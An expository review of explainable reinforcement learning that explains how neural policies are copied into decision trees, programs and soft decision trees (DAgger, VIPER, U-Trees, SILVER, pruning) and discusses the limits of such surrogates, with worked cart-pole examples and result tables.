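# Explaining reinforcement learning agents with a secondary model: the main approaches and their limits

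## What is a secondary explanatory model, and why train one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used this method to build systems that play Go and StarCraft, control robots and time traffic lights. In most of these systems a neural network picks the actions, and looking at the numbers inside the network does not show why it picks one action over another.

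One common response is to leave the network unchanged and add a simpler model beside it. The network that controls the agent is called the acting policy. The second model, which people read but which controls nothing, is called an explanatory model. It may be a decision tree trained to make the same choices as the network, or a causal diagram of what each action causes. Surveys usually group saliency maps with these models. A saliency map is a picture of how much each part of the input affects the agent's output, and an ordinary one doesn't involve a second trained model. Partly for that reason, surveys differ in what they include in the subject.

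### Balancing a pole

The standard teaching example is a cart on a frictionless track with a hinged pole on top. The pole starts almost upright and falls unless something moves the cart underneath it. The Farama Foundation, which maintains a widely used library of test environments, documents one version in *Cart Pole*. At every time step, the agent receives four numbers that make up the state: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent can push the cart left or right, always with the same force. Each step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the episode reaches 500 steps.

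Mathematically, this is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The state therefore has to include the velocities, because the angle alone doesn't distinguish a pole that is swinging back towards vertical from one that is about to fall.

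A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the total of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a pole that stays up for all 500 steps gives a return of about 99.3, and one that falls after 20 steps gives about 18.2.

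The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state if the agent keeps following π. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Q(s, a) equals the expected reward for that step plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Suppose the pole is tipping to the right. A push to the right brings the cart back under it, and if the policy then balances the pole to the end, the Q-value of that push is about 99. If a push to the left topples the pole in ten steps, its Q-value is about 9.6. An agent with good estimates of its Q-values can take the action with the highest one, and many learning algorithms work this way.

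Both pushes earn the same immediate reward, so the difference between them shows up only later. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023), a review of 189 studies, gives long-term consequences like this as a reason why explanation methods from supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) are not enough for reinforcement learning. Those methods are designed for one-off predictions and don't account for the later effects of an agent's decision.

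### Why the network is hard to read

If the cart-pole had only a few dozen possible states, the agent could keep its Q-values in a table. Anyone could then look up a state and see that the agent pushed left because left had the higher value. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) uses such a table as its simple example of a readable policy. But positions and angles vary continuously, so no table can list every combination. Milani, Topin and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that methods for large or continuous problems therefore replace the table with an approximating function, most commonly a neural network.

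A small network for the cart-pole, with two hidden layers of 64 units, contains 4,610 adjustable numbers. A person can inspect all of them, but no single number necessarily represents "the pole is leaning" or "the cart is near the edge", and many of them contribute to every push. Working through the arithmetic reproduces a decision but does not give a reason that a person could check or use to predict the next one. The cart-pole is also a toy problem, whereas an agent that learns the game Flappy Bird from the screen takes in four 80-by-80-pixel images at a time.

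Bekkemoen argues that explanations matter even if the pole stays up, because the return may leave out much of what people care about once the agent is in use. Designers cannot write all of it down as a formula, including, for example, how the agent should cope when the real environment differs from the training environment. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add that people do not use systems they distrust, and that recital 71 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lists an explanation among the safeguards for automated decisions. They also point out that good performance can hide faults, and cite image classifiers that were more than 99% certain about pictures no human could recognise. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, give the example of a self-driving car that brakes suddenly, where someone has to find out whether the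 cause was an animal on the road or a failing sensor.

### Before or after training, one decision or all of them

Designers can deal with the problem in advance by using an intrinsically interpretable policy, one simple enough for a person to read directly, such as a small decision tree that itself pushes the cart. Or they can train whatever works best and then produce a post hoc explanation, which is an explanation made after training for a model that was not designed to be readable.

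The reasons for explaining a policy post hoc are mainly practical. Restricting the acting policy to a readable form may reduce its performance, whereas explaining it afterwards does not. Puiutta and Veith suspect that it is also easier to simplify a complex model that already works than to build a simple one that works from the start. The drawback, they say, is that a complex model is harder to explain in a simple and satisfying way, whereas an intrinsically interpretable model usually explains itself accurately.

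Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for a single decision, such as why the agent just pushed left, while a global explanation describes the whole policy. A tree that copies the whole policy can provide both, because the full tree describes the policy and the path that one state takes through it explains one decision. Puiutta and Veith accordingly list two kinds of tree as both local and global.

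### What the explanatory model represents

Knowing what the explanatory model represents helps identify what an explanation could get wrong. Timing and scope are of little use for this.

Trees and short programs usually represent the agent's choices. Such a model is a surrogate, a model trained to give the same output as the acting policy. *ORCAID* (2026) states the general task: given a neural policy π, learn a small π̂ whose actions are close to those of π. Milani and colleagues describe the training as a classification problem, in which one runs the agent, records the states it meets, labels each state with the network's action, and fits a tree to the labels. This is a form of distillation, which means training a simpler model on the outputs of a more complex one. For the cart-pole, the resulting tree might begin "if the pole leans right and is swinging right, push right". The surrogate's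 fidelity is how often, or how closely, it agrees with the network on a specified set of states.

Some surrogates copy Q-values instead of actions, so they also capture how much more value the network assigns to one action than another. Liu and colleagues did this in 2018 with a tree that has a small linear formula at each leaf. In the cart-pole figures that Puiutta and Veith reproduce from that work, the pole's angle has nearly four times the influence of the next most influential feature, the cart's velocity.

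A surrogate doesn't have to be readable. Rajapakse and colleagues train a neural network as the surrogate, then train more networks on the same data with certain stretches of behaviour left out. They use the change in reward to judge how much each stretch mattered.

Causal models represent the effects of actions. For the cart-pole, a causal diagram might run from "push right" to the cart's velocity, then to the pole's angular velocity and angle, and finally to whether the episode continues. Following the arrows answers "why push right?" in terms of what the push achieves. Following the arrows from "push left" helps answer "why not left?". The best-known design is the action influence model of Madumal and colleagues, a causal graph of state variables whose arrows are labelled with the agent's actions. Milani and colleagues class it with methods that model how the environment responds to the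 agent. Even an accurate model of what a push does doesn't establish whether the network computed anything similar.

A saliency map shows how sensitive a network's output is to each part of its input. One common method is to blur a small patch of the input image, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. Repeating this across the image gives every region a score. For the cart-pole, one could slightly change each of the four inputs in turn. These tests run the acting policy itself, so there is no second model that might disagree with it.

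Some methods closely related to saliency maps do train a second model, however. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the use of LIME, a general method first developed for classifiers. LIME generates many slightly altered versions of one state, collects the policy's response to each, and fits a linear model to the responses, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original state. As with a saliency map, the output is a score for each part of the input, but these scores are the coefficients of the linear model, which acts as a local surrogate for the policy.

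### How the surveys divide the field

Puiutta and Veith wrote what they believed to be the first survey of explainable reinforcement learning. Their main finding was that most methods mimic and simplify a complex model, and few start from a simple one. They based this on a table of selected papers from 2010 to 2020, which lists twelve post hoc methods and three intrinsic ones. The sample is small, and "mimic" is a poor description of some of the twelve. For instance, reward decomposition splits the reward into named components so that people can compare two actions component by component. It doesn't copy a policy, and Milani and colleagues say the designer makes the split before the agent starts learning.

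Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers and found different proportions. Among the works that yield an interpretable policy, 34 train a surrogate and 54 learn a readable policy directly, although Saulières says twelve of those 54 were not aiming at interpretability. Of the 34 surrogates, 17 are decision trees. Saliency maps account for 32 papers and causal models for five. Copying the policy is therefore well established, and *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) calls it mature, but by these counts it makes up far less than half of the field.

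The later surveys have mostly stopped using post hoc and intrinsic as their main headings. Milani and colleagues ask which part of the learning problem an explanation concerns: the features behind a single action, the training process and the decision process, or long-term behaviour. Saulières asks what the explanation is about, and counts 176 works on the policy as a whole, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of actions. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort by features, states, training data and the model itself, and extend the subject to language models trained with reinforcement learning. The same three explanatory tools land in different places:

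| Survey | Tree copied from a policy | Causal model of actions | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | Post hoc | Post hoc, local | Post hoc |
| Milani and colleagues | Feature importance | Learning process and decision process | Feature importance |
| Cheng and colleagues | Model level | No heading of its own | Feature level |
| Saulières | Policy level | Action level | Action level |

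Other classification schemes exist. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides the work into explanations of the agent's model, the reward, the state and the task. Bekkemoen places intrinsic explainability between interpretable agents and post hoc methods. Saulières says the field has no agreed taxonomy.

Some of the disagreement is only about labels, but the boundary of "post hoc" is hard to draw. Puiutta and Veith define post hoc explanation as creating a second, simpler model, but they give saliency maps as an example, which do not fit that definition. Saulières, like Rajapakse and colleagues, counts any explanation produced after training. Only about half of saliency maps qualify under this definition, because 15 of the 32 papers in Saulières's count rely on attention mechanisms, which are usually modules inside the acting network.

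Programs are hard to classify for a different reason. Verma and colleagues (2018) used a trained neural network to guide the search for a short program that drives a simulated racing car. Puiutta and Veith classify this method as intrinsic, presumably because the finished program can do the driving. Milani and colleagues group it with the surrogates, as does Saulières. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* treats it as a separate question whether a surrogate only explains the policy or can also run in its place.

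When a surrogate is used only for explanation, people read one model while a different one chooses the actions. This is the central criticism of the whole approach. As Milani and colleagues write, "the explanation is still the approximated model, not the original policy".

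## How is a neural policy copied into a decision tree or a short program?

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. Each branching point tests one input against a threshold, such as whether the pole leans more than 2 degrees to the right, and each endpoint, or leaf, holds an action. The simplest way to copy a network into a tree is plain imitation, which runs the network for some episodes, labels each state with the network's action, and fits the tree to those examples.

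The usual tool for the fitting is CART, a general-purpose algorithm from 1984. It starts with all the recorded states in one group and tries out thresholds on every input. It keeps the threshold that leaves the two new groups as uniform as possible in their actions, then repeats the search inside each group. A common measure of uniformity is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σp², where p is each action's share of the group. A group with equal numbers of left and right pushes has an impurity of 0.5, and a group with 90% left pushes has an impurity of 0.18. (Soft decision trees, whose branching points send an input both ways, need a different kind of training.)

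*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies this procedure to a team of communicating agents. The training data are 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes, with 50 numbers describing each state. For each agent, CART searches for the tree that disagrees with the network on as few pairs as possible without exceeding a set depth. The paper measures fidelity on another 20,000 pairs. With a limit of 15 questions per decision, each tree has about 1,800 branching points, and with a limit of 20 it has about 4,200. Even with the smaller tree, tracing a single decision through 15 questions is much easier than reading all 1,800 branching points to learn what the policy does in general.

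### Why plain imitation fails, and how DAgger repairs it

High fidelity on such pairs doesn't guarantee that the tree can replace the network, because every pair comes from an episode that the network controlled. Suppose the network never lets the pole lean more than 2 degrees. If the tree takes over, one wrong push may tip the pole to 5 degrees, a lean that appears nowhere in the data. The tree's next action is then little better than a guess, which makes further mistakes more likely.

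*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a copy can perform than the original policy. Let T be the number of steps in an episode and ε the copy's error rate on the states that the original policy visits. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the copy's total loss can exceed the original's by as much as T²ε, because there are T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and a mistake can spoil up to T steps. In a 500-step cart-pole episode, an error rate of 0.1% would mean one mistake every two episodes if the mistakes stayed isolated, but the bound allows a loss of 250 steps, half the episode. Some problems do reach this worst case.

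Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects training states while the copy is in control. In the first round, the network controls the agent, and the researcher fits a tree to its choices as before. In the second round, the tree controls the agent and reaches states the network would have avoided. The researcher looks up the action the network would have taken in each state, adds these pairs to the earlier ones, and uses CART to fit a new tree to all of them. After a set number of rounds, the researcher keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

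For the cart-pole, the second round adds the missing states in which the pole leans 5 degrees, each labelled with the network's corrective push. Labelling thousands of extra states would be tedious for a human expert, but the network can do it almost instantly. The labels are only as good as the network, though, which may have had little training in states it normally avoids.

DAgger changes the bound on lost reward from T²ε to roughly uTε. In the new bound, ε is the error rate of the best available copy on the states that the successive copies visit, and u is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the original policy takes over immediately afterwards. If the original can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

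### VIPER: counting mistakes by what they cost

In the cart-pole, many pushes hardly matter. An upright, motionless pole survives a push in either direction, whereas a wrong push at 11 degrees can end the episode. DAgger in its standard form counts each of these as one mistake. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which uses the network's Q-values to distinguish them. The algorithm runs as follows:

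1. Start with an empty dataset and put the network in control.
2. Run the current controller for M episodes. Record each state it reaches, together with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these pairs to the ones from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the pooled pairs, picking each pair with a probability proportional to its weight.
5. Fit a tree to this training set with CART, and put that tree in control for the next round.
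6. After N rounds, compare the N trees and keep the best.

Apart from step 4, this is DAgger. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

which is the value of the network's own choice minus the value of the worst action available. Take a state where the two possible pushes have Q-values of 10 and 9.5. Its weight is 0.5. In a state with Q-values of 10 and 0, the weight is 10, so VIPER draws that state 20 times as often. CART itself needs no modification. Since the high-stakes state appears about 20 times in the training set for every appearance of the other, a tree that gets it wrong makes about 20 times as many errors.

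The weight can overstate how much a wrong choice matters when there are more than two actions. With Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0, a state gets a weight of 10 even though a tree that picks the second action loses only 0.1. Some networks output action probabilities but no Q-values, and for those Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability instead. A state with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 then has a weight of about 4.6, compared with 0.4 for a state with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. This treats the network's confidence as a measure of how much the choice of action matters. One formulation of reinforcement learning justifies that, but the measure may not be accurate for every network.

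The weighting also gives a better bound on lost return. For any copy, the return lost relative to the network equals T times the average of V(s) − Q(s, a), where s ranges over the states that the copy visits and a is the copy's action. Bastani and colleagues use this identity to prove that, after enough rounds and with high probability, at least one of the copies loses no more than Tε plus a term that barely grows with T, where ε is now the weighted training error. This bound weights each mistake by the stakes in the state where it occurs, so it doesn't need DAgger's factor u, which multiplies every mistake by the worst possible loss.

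Counting how often a policy agrees with the best one can favour a policy that earns less reward. In one example, the largest reward lies just off a corridor, near its left end, and an agent gets it by walking left and then stepping down at the correct spot. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the best policy at only one step, but it walks past the reward and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees at every step except the last, yet it reaches a reward at the other end that is almost as large.

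The guarantee doesn't strictly cover trees, because the proof needs a training loss that is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) in the policy's parameters, and a tree's loss isn't. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their use of CART as a heuristic.

### What the VIPER trees achieved

The largest game used to test VIPER was Atari Pong. The network played from screen images and scored a perfect 21. The decision tree instead received a short list of numbers, including the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. After 80 rounds of ten games each, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (counting both branching points and leaves) that also scored 21. Because the tree and the network take different inputs, the tree can't show how the network gets from pixels to a move, even when it matches the network's moves.

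A tree needed 31 nodes for a perfect score on a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The tree for cart-pole needed only three nodes, a single question with two answers, so that task is a weak test of any method for explaining networks. A tree for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, reached a return of 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but needed 9,757 nodes.

In Atari Pong, VIPER achieved a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues think VIPER's weighted sampling is the likely reason, but later results suggest it may not be an advantage in general. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) found that, for trees small enough to read, VIPER's sampling gave no better performance than DAgger's. The same work cites a 2024 test by Vos and Verwer in which VIPER averaged only 367 on the 500-step cart-pole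 task.

Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly so that they could prove things about them. In simplified Pong, the ball's motion and the tree's responses both follow linear rules within each region of the state space. The claim that the paddle always returns the ball can therefore be written as a finite list of linear inequalities, and a program called Z3 can search for a starting position that violates it. Z3 found that the paddle can oscillate and miss when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. The researchers tried adding a question at the top of the tree and, separately, making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved that the controller never loses. Each run took under five seconds.

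The original network did not miss the ball from that starting position, so the flaw was in the tree alone. Bastani and colleagues note that they had no way of knowing whether the network failed from some other position. Neither the flaw nor the later proof is evidence about the network. This is not a problem for their project, because they want the tree to replace the network as the acting policy, but it is a serious one for anyone who leaves the network in control and cites the proof to show that it is safe.

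Their other proofs have narrower scope. The safety proof for the cart-pole covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. When they tried to show that a cart-pole controller settles at the upright position, they found that neither the tree nor the network did, although both had perfect scores. They obtained a stable tree only by copying a conventional engineering controller instead of the network. Trees are much faster to verify, however. Measuring how far the inputs can change before the action changes took under three seconds per state for the Pong tree. For a comparable network, a specialised verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and failed to finish a fifth within an hour.

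### Copying Q-values: Linear Model U-Trees

VIPER uses Q-values to choose its training data, but the finished tree outputs only actions. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) copies the Q-values themselves. It builds a separate tree for each action, and each leaf contains a weighted sum of the inputs. To choose an action, one evaluates every tree and takes the action with the highest predicted Q-value.

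Each tree starts as a single leaf containing a linear formula, which the algorithm adjusts on successive batches of data. If the fit stops improving enough, the algorithm splits the leaf at the threshold that best separates high Q-values from low ones, and both new leaves start with the old formula. A linear formula can cover a region where an ordinary tree would need many constants, so the tree needs fewer leaves.

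Liu and colleagues collected data in two ways. One used the log of the network's own training, with the finished network supplying a Q-value for every recorded state and action. The other, which they call active play, generated new episodes with the finished network, starting with random actions and gradually shifting to the network's choices. They compared the trees with several standard tree-fitting methods, first on the error in the Q-values and then on the average return over 100 games. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and a score of −200 means failure in every game:

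| Model | Average error in Q-values | Leaves | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | – | −126.4 |
| M5 tree with linear formulas | 0.183 | 240 | −178.7 |
| M5 tree with constants | 0.265 | 780 | −200.0 |
| CART | 0.284 | 1,772 | −157.2 |
| Linear Model U-Tree, training log | 0.467 | 621 | −154.6 |
| Linear Model U-Tree, active play | 0.475 | 453 | −149.9 |

The trees with the largest errors in this table play best, and one of the trees with smaller errors never gets up the hill. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The network made many poor choices early in training, and the standard methods fit those early states as closely as the later ones. Their algorithm gives more weight to recent data, from when the network was playing well. The gap between the actions' Q-values also matters. If two actions have Q-values of −29.6 and −30.0, an error of 0.3 in each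 can reverse the choice, while a much larger error that affects both equally leaves the choice unchanged.

In the cart-pole, the active-play tree had 416 leaves and scored 147.9 against the network's 175.5. In Flappy Bird, it had 229 leaves and scored 103.3 against 123.4. These trees were the best copies in the comparison, but each scored around a sixth less than its network. How readable the trees are depends on the inputs. A Mountain Car leaf can yield a sensible rule, such as pushing right when the car has almost stopped on the left slope. Liu and colleagues count 6,400 input features in Flappy Bird, and a formula with a weight for each pixel is no easier to read than part of a network. Liu and colleagues therefore highlight the most influential pixels on the screen instead.

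### Copying a policy into a program

A short program can combine several inputs and refer back to earlier readings, which an ordinary tree can do only if someone adds those combinations and earlier readings as inputs. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) use a neural network to guide the search for such programs. The user first writes a sketch, a grammar that restricts the program's form. For TORCS, a car-racing simulator, the sketch allows if-then-else rules that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller computes its output from the current gap between a sensor reading and its target, the sum of recent gaps, and the latest change in the reading. Within this sketch, the search has to find the conditions for the rules and the numerical parameters.

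First, a trained network drives one lap while the researchers record its sensor readings and actions. The algorithm generates a set of programs that imitate these actions, tests them on the track and keeps the one with the highest reward. In each round after that, the current program drives a lap, the network supplies the action it would have taken in every situation on that lap, and the algorithm adds these examples to the earlier ones, as in DAgger. The algorithm then lists programs with a similar structure, tunes their constants and picks the one whose actions most closely match the network's. It stops when the reward no longer improves.

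One resulting program, which anyone who knows what a PID controller is can read, controls acceleration using two of the 29 available sensors. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise.

The programs drove more slowly than the networks. On the easier of two tracks, the network averaged 54.3 seconds a lap and the program 61.6. On the harder track, Aalborg, the network took 1:50 and the program 2:39. Verma and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which were necessary. Without the laps driven by the program itself, a 12-hour search found no program that could finish the race on either track, which strongly supports DAgger's central idea in practice. The search also failed on both tracks without the sketch. Without the network as a guide, it found a slow program for the easier track and none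 for Aalborg.

The program also steered much more smoothly than the network. On the easier track, the standard deviation of steering actions was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network. On four tracks that neither had been trained on, the network crashed every time, while the program always finished. Verma and colleagues present this as an advantage of programs, and it is one if the program will replace the network. But if the program is meant to describe the network, it gets an important part of the network's behavior wrong, because it doesn't reproduce the crashes.

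A later test casts doubt on whether the programs handled new tracks well because of their format. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove slowly. They trained new networks with a reward function that halved the reward for speed. Of 30 networks, 13 learned to complete the easier track, and roughly seven in ten of those also finished each of the two related unseen tracks. Only four of 15 learned the harder track, Aalborg, but all four finished both of its related unseen tracks. These networks were hard to train, but the successful ones show that a neural policy can also transfer to these tracks.

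Verma and colleagues also tested the cart-pole, in a version where the maximum score is 200 and 195 counts as solving the task. The network scored 197.5, and the programs scored 183.2 or 143.2, depending on how the search tuned their constants. The program printed in their paper is a single rule that compares the sum of recent cart positions with the pole's angular velocity. It doesn't use the pole's angle, which was by far the most influential input in Liu and colleagues' tree. The two surrogates copied different networks, so they don't contradict each other. But different readable rules can balance the pole fairly well, so a rule's success doesn't show that a network uses the same inputs.

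There is no general answer to whether a tree or some other form makes the better copy. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled networks into several kinds of small program and found that no kind offered the best balance of readability and performance across tasks.

### Surrogates that use Shapley values

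Some recent work combines surrogates with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team, which in this case are the policy's inputs. Suppose a policy pushes right with probability 0.5 when neither the pole's angle nor its velocity is known, 0.8 when only the angle is known, 0.7 when only the velocity is known, and 0.9 when both are. Adding the angle raises the probability by 0.3 if it is added first and by 0.2 if it is added after the velocity, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The velocity's Shapley value is 0.15, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.4.

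*From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) introduced SILVER, a method that uses Shapley values to choose the surrogate's training data. It computes the Shapley values of all the inputs in each recorded state and groups states with similar values into one cluster per action. It then picks states on the boundary between clusters and fits a linear formula to them. This works for tasks with two actions and a few meaningful inputs, such as the cart-pole.

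*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to Atari games. A neural network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers. The method then looks for one boundary state for each pair of actions and labels it with the action the acting policy would take there. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs, so each of its surrogates learned from just 36 states out of 1,000 episodes of play. Road Runner has 18 actions and 153 pairs. A revised version of the paper (Qian and Zhao, 2026) reports that one Ms. Pac-Man surrogate agreed with its network on 82.9% of states but played poorly, while a tree for Road Runner agreed on only 54.7% and scored higher than the network.

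*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) appears to be a reworking of the same project. Qian and Zhao co-wrote both papers, and the Atari games, the 16-number compression, the training algorithms and much of the text are the same. The user-study questions printed in *ReShap* refer to inputs and values that fit the earlier paper's tree, not the one in *ReShap*. The two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other, or of Li and colleagues' original method, which comes from a different group.

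The main change is that *ReShap* drops the boundary states. It fits each surrogate to every state that the network visited in 1,000 episodes, and it uses Shapley values only to describe which inputs matter. The copying step is therefore plain imitation on the network's own states, without DAgger's correction. The surrogates were a tree, a logistic regression (which computes a score for each action and picks the highest) and a linear regression that predicts the action's number. The results below give each surrogate's return as a percentage of its network's. PPO, DQN and A2C are the algorithms that trained the networks:

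| Game and network | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

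The table leaves out the A2C networks for the two Atari games because each repeated a single action throughout, which any surrogate can copy perfectly. Linear regression fails because action numbers are arbitrary labels. A prediction halfway between actions 2 and 4 comes out as action 3, which may be unrelated to either.

In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the tree agreed with the DQN on 78.0% of states and the logistic regression agreed with it on 73.0%. But the tree earned less than half the DQN's return, while the logistic regression earned nearly twice the DQN's return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for choosing a controller but is odd for choosing an explanation, because a surrogate that earns nearly twice the DQN's return is evidently not behaving like the DQN.

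The Atari trees are also harder to understand than they look, because they ask questions such as "is feature 13 at most 0.81?", where feature 13 is a neural network output with no stated meaning. A reader can follow the path to an action without learning whether a ghost was nearby. *ReShap* shows its trees only to a depth of three, but its returns and fidelity scores come from the full trees, whose sizes it doesn't give.

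### Pruning a tree after copying

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) is about tree size. Ringer and Tokic copied neural networks for ten control tasks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves, using the distillation procedure from *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and then pruned the trees. The tree-learning algorithm CART tended to use all the leaves it was allowed, even for the cart-pole task, where far fewer would have been enough.

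Before pruning, the copies did well on the simpler tasks. The cart-pole tree scored 488 out of 500, and the Mountain Car tree was within a point of its network. On harder tasks, the limit of 1,024 leaves was probably too low. The half-cheetah tree scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898, and a tree for a two-legged walking robot scored 1,815 against 3,917. *SPOT* (2025) describes a broader problem with copying, called an imitation gap. The best readable policy for a task may behave quite differently from the best network, so a tree that imitates the network may be worse than one trained directly on the return.

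Ringer and Tokic compared three ways of pruning. The first limits the tree's depth, and the second stops splitting groups in which a single action already dominates. The third runs the tree, counts how often the agent's states pass through each node, and removes the least-used nodes in batches. A rarely used node can still be vital, such as one that prevents an imminent crash, so the algorithm runs the tree again after each cut. If the return has fallen too far, it rejects the cut and tries smaller batches to find which removals caused the drop. After every cut, it also merges neighbouring leaves that hold the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour.

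The third method gave the best results in most tasks. In cart-pole, it reduced the tree to six leaves with no loss of performance. In a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the full tree of 1,024 leaves earned 90% of the network's return, and a tree of 32 leaves still earned 78%. But trees with 116 to 126 leaves earned only 52% to 62%. Scores varied widely between episodes, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

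Ringer and Tokic accept or reject each cut to the tree by its effect on return, not on agreement with the network, so a pruned tree can keep its score while its choices drift away from the network's. Even before pruning, the tree scored 233 in the standard version of LunarLander, while the network scored 149. They suggest that the network had overfitted and that a simpler policy generalised better. If so, the tree is the better policy, but it leaves out whatever made the network land badly, which someone investigating the network would probably most want to know.

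## What do soft decision trees show about a policy?

An ordinary decision tree tests one input at each branching point and sends each state down a single path. A soft decision tree combines all the inputs into one score at each branching point and sends the state down both branches, in proportions that depend on the score. Frosst and Hinton (2017) designed the best-known version to classify images, in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, and researchers in reinforcement learning later used it to copy policies.

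Frosst and Hinton gave up on interpreting a network unit by unit and instead trained a decision tree to produce the same outputs in a completely different way. Like Bastani and colleagues, they intended the tree to replace the network.

### From input to action

At branching point i, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ))

Here x is the list of inputs, wᵢ holds one learned weight for each input, and bᵢ is a learned constant called the bias. Frosst and Hinton call the set of weights a filter. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. The inverse temperature β controls how sharp the division is.

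A leaf's path probability is the product of the branch probabilities along the way to it. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, learned in training and the same for every input. Frosst and Hinton call the leaves "bigots" because they are experts that ignore the input.

This example uses a depth-two tree for the cart-pole, with invented weights and β = 1. The pole leans 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to the right and is still falling.

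| | Cart position | Cart velocity | Pole angle | Angular velocity | Bias | Score | Probability of right-hand branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – | – | – |
| Top branching point | 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Lower left | 1 | −1 | 5 | 1 | −2.1 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Lower right | −1 | 0.5 | 8 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

The top score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.0, so 88% of the probability goes to the right-hand side of the tree and 12% to the left. The lower branching points divide those shares again among four leaves:

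| Leaf, from left to right | Path probability | Leaf's probability of pushing right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 × 0.73 = 0.09 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.12 × 0.27 = 0.03 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.88 × 0.45 = 0.40 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.88 × 0.55 = 0.48 | 0.80 |

The tree can produce an action in two ways. The first uses only the leaf with the highest path probability, D, which favours a push to the right with a probability of 0.80. The second averages all four leaves, weighted by their path probabilities. This gives a push to the right a probability of only 0.44, so the tree now favours a push to the left in the same state.

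Frosst and Hinton found that averaging over all the leaves was marginally more accurate on images, but they used the single best leaf because its decisions are easier to explain. The explanation is then the filters on the path to that leaf and the branch taken at each. In a tree of depth eight, that is eight filters, whereas an average depends on all 255.

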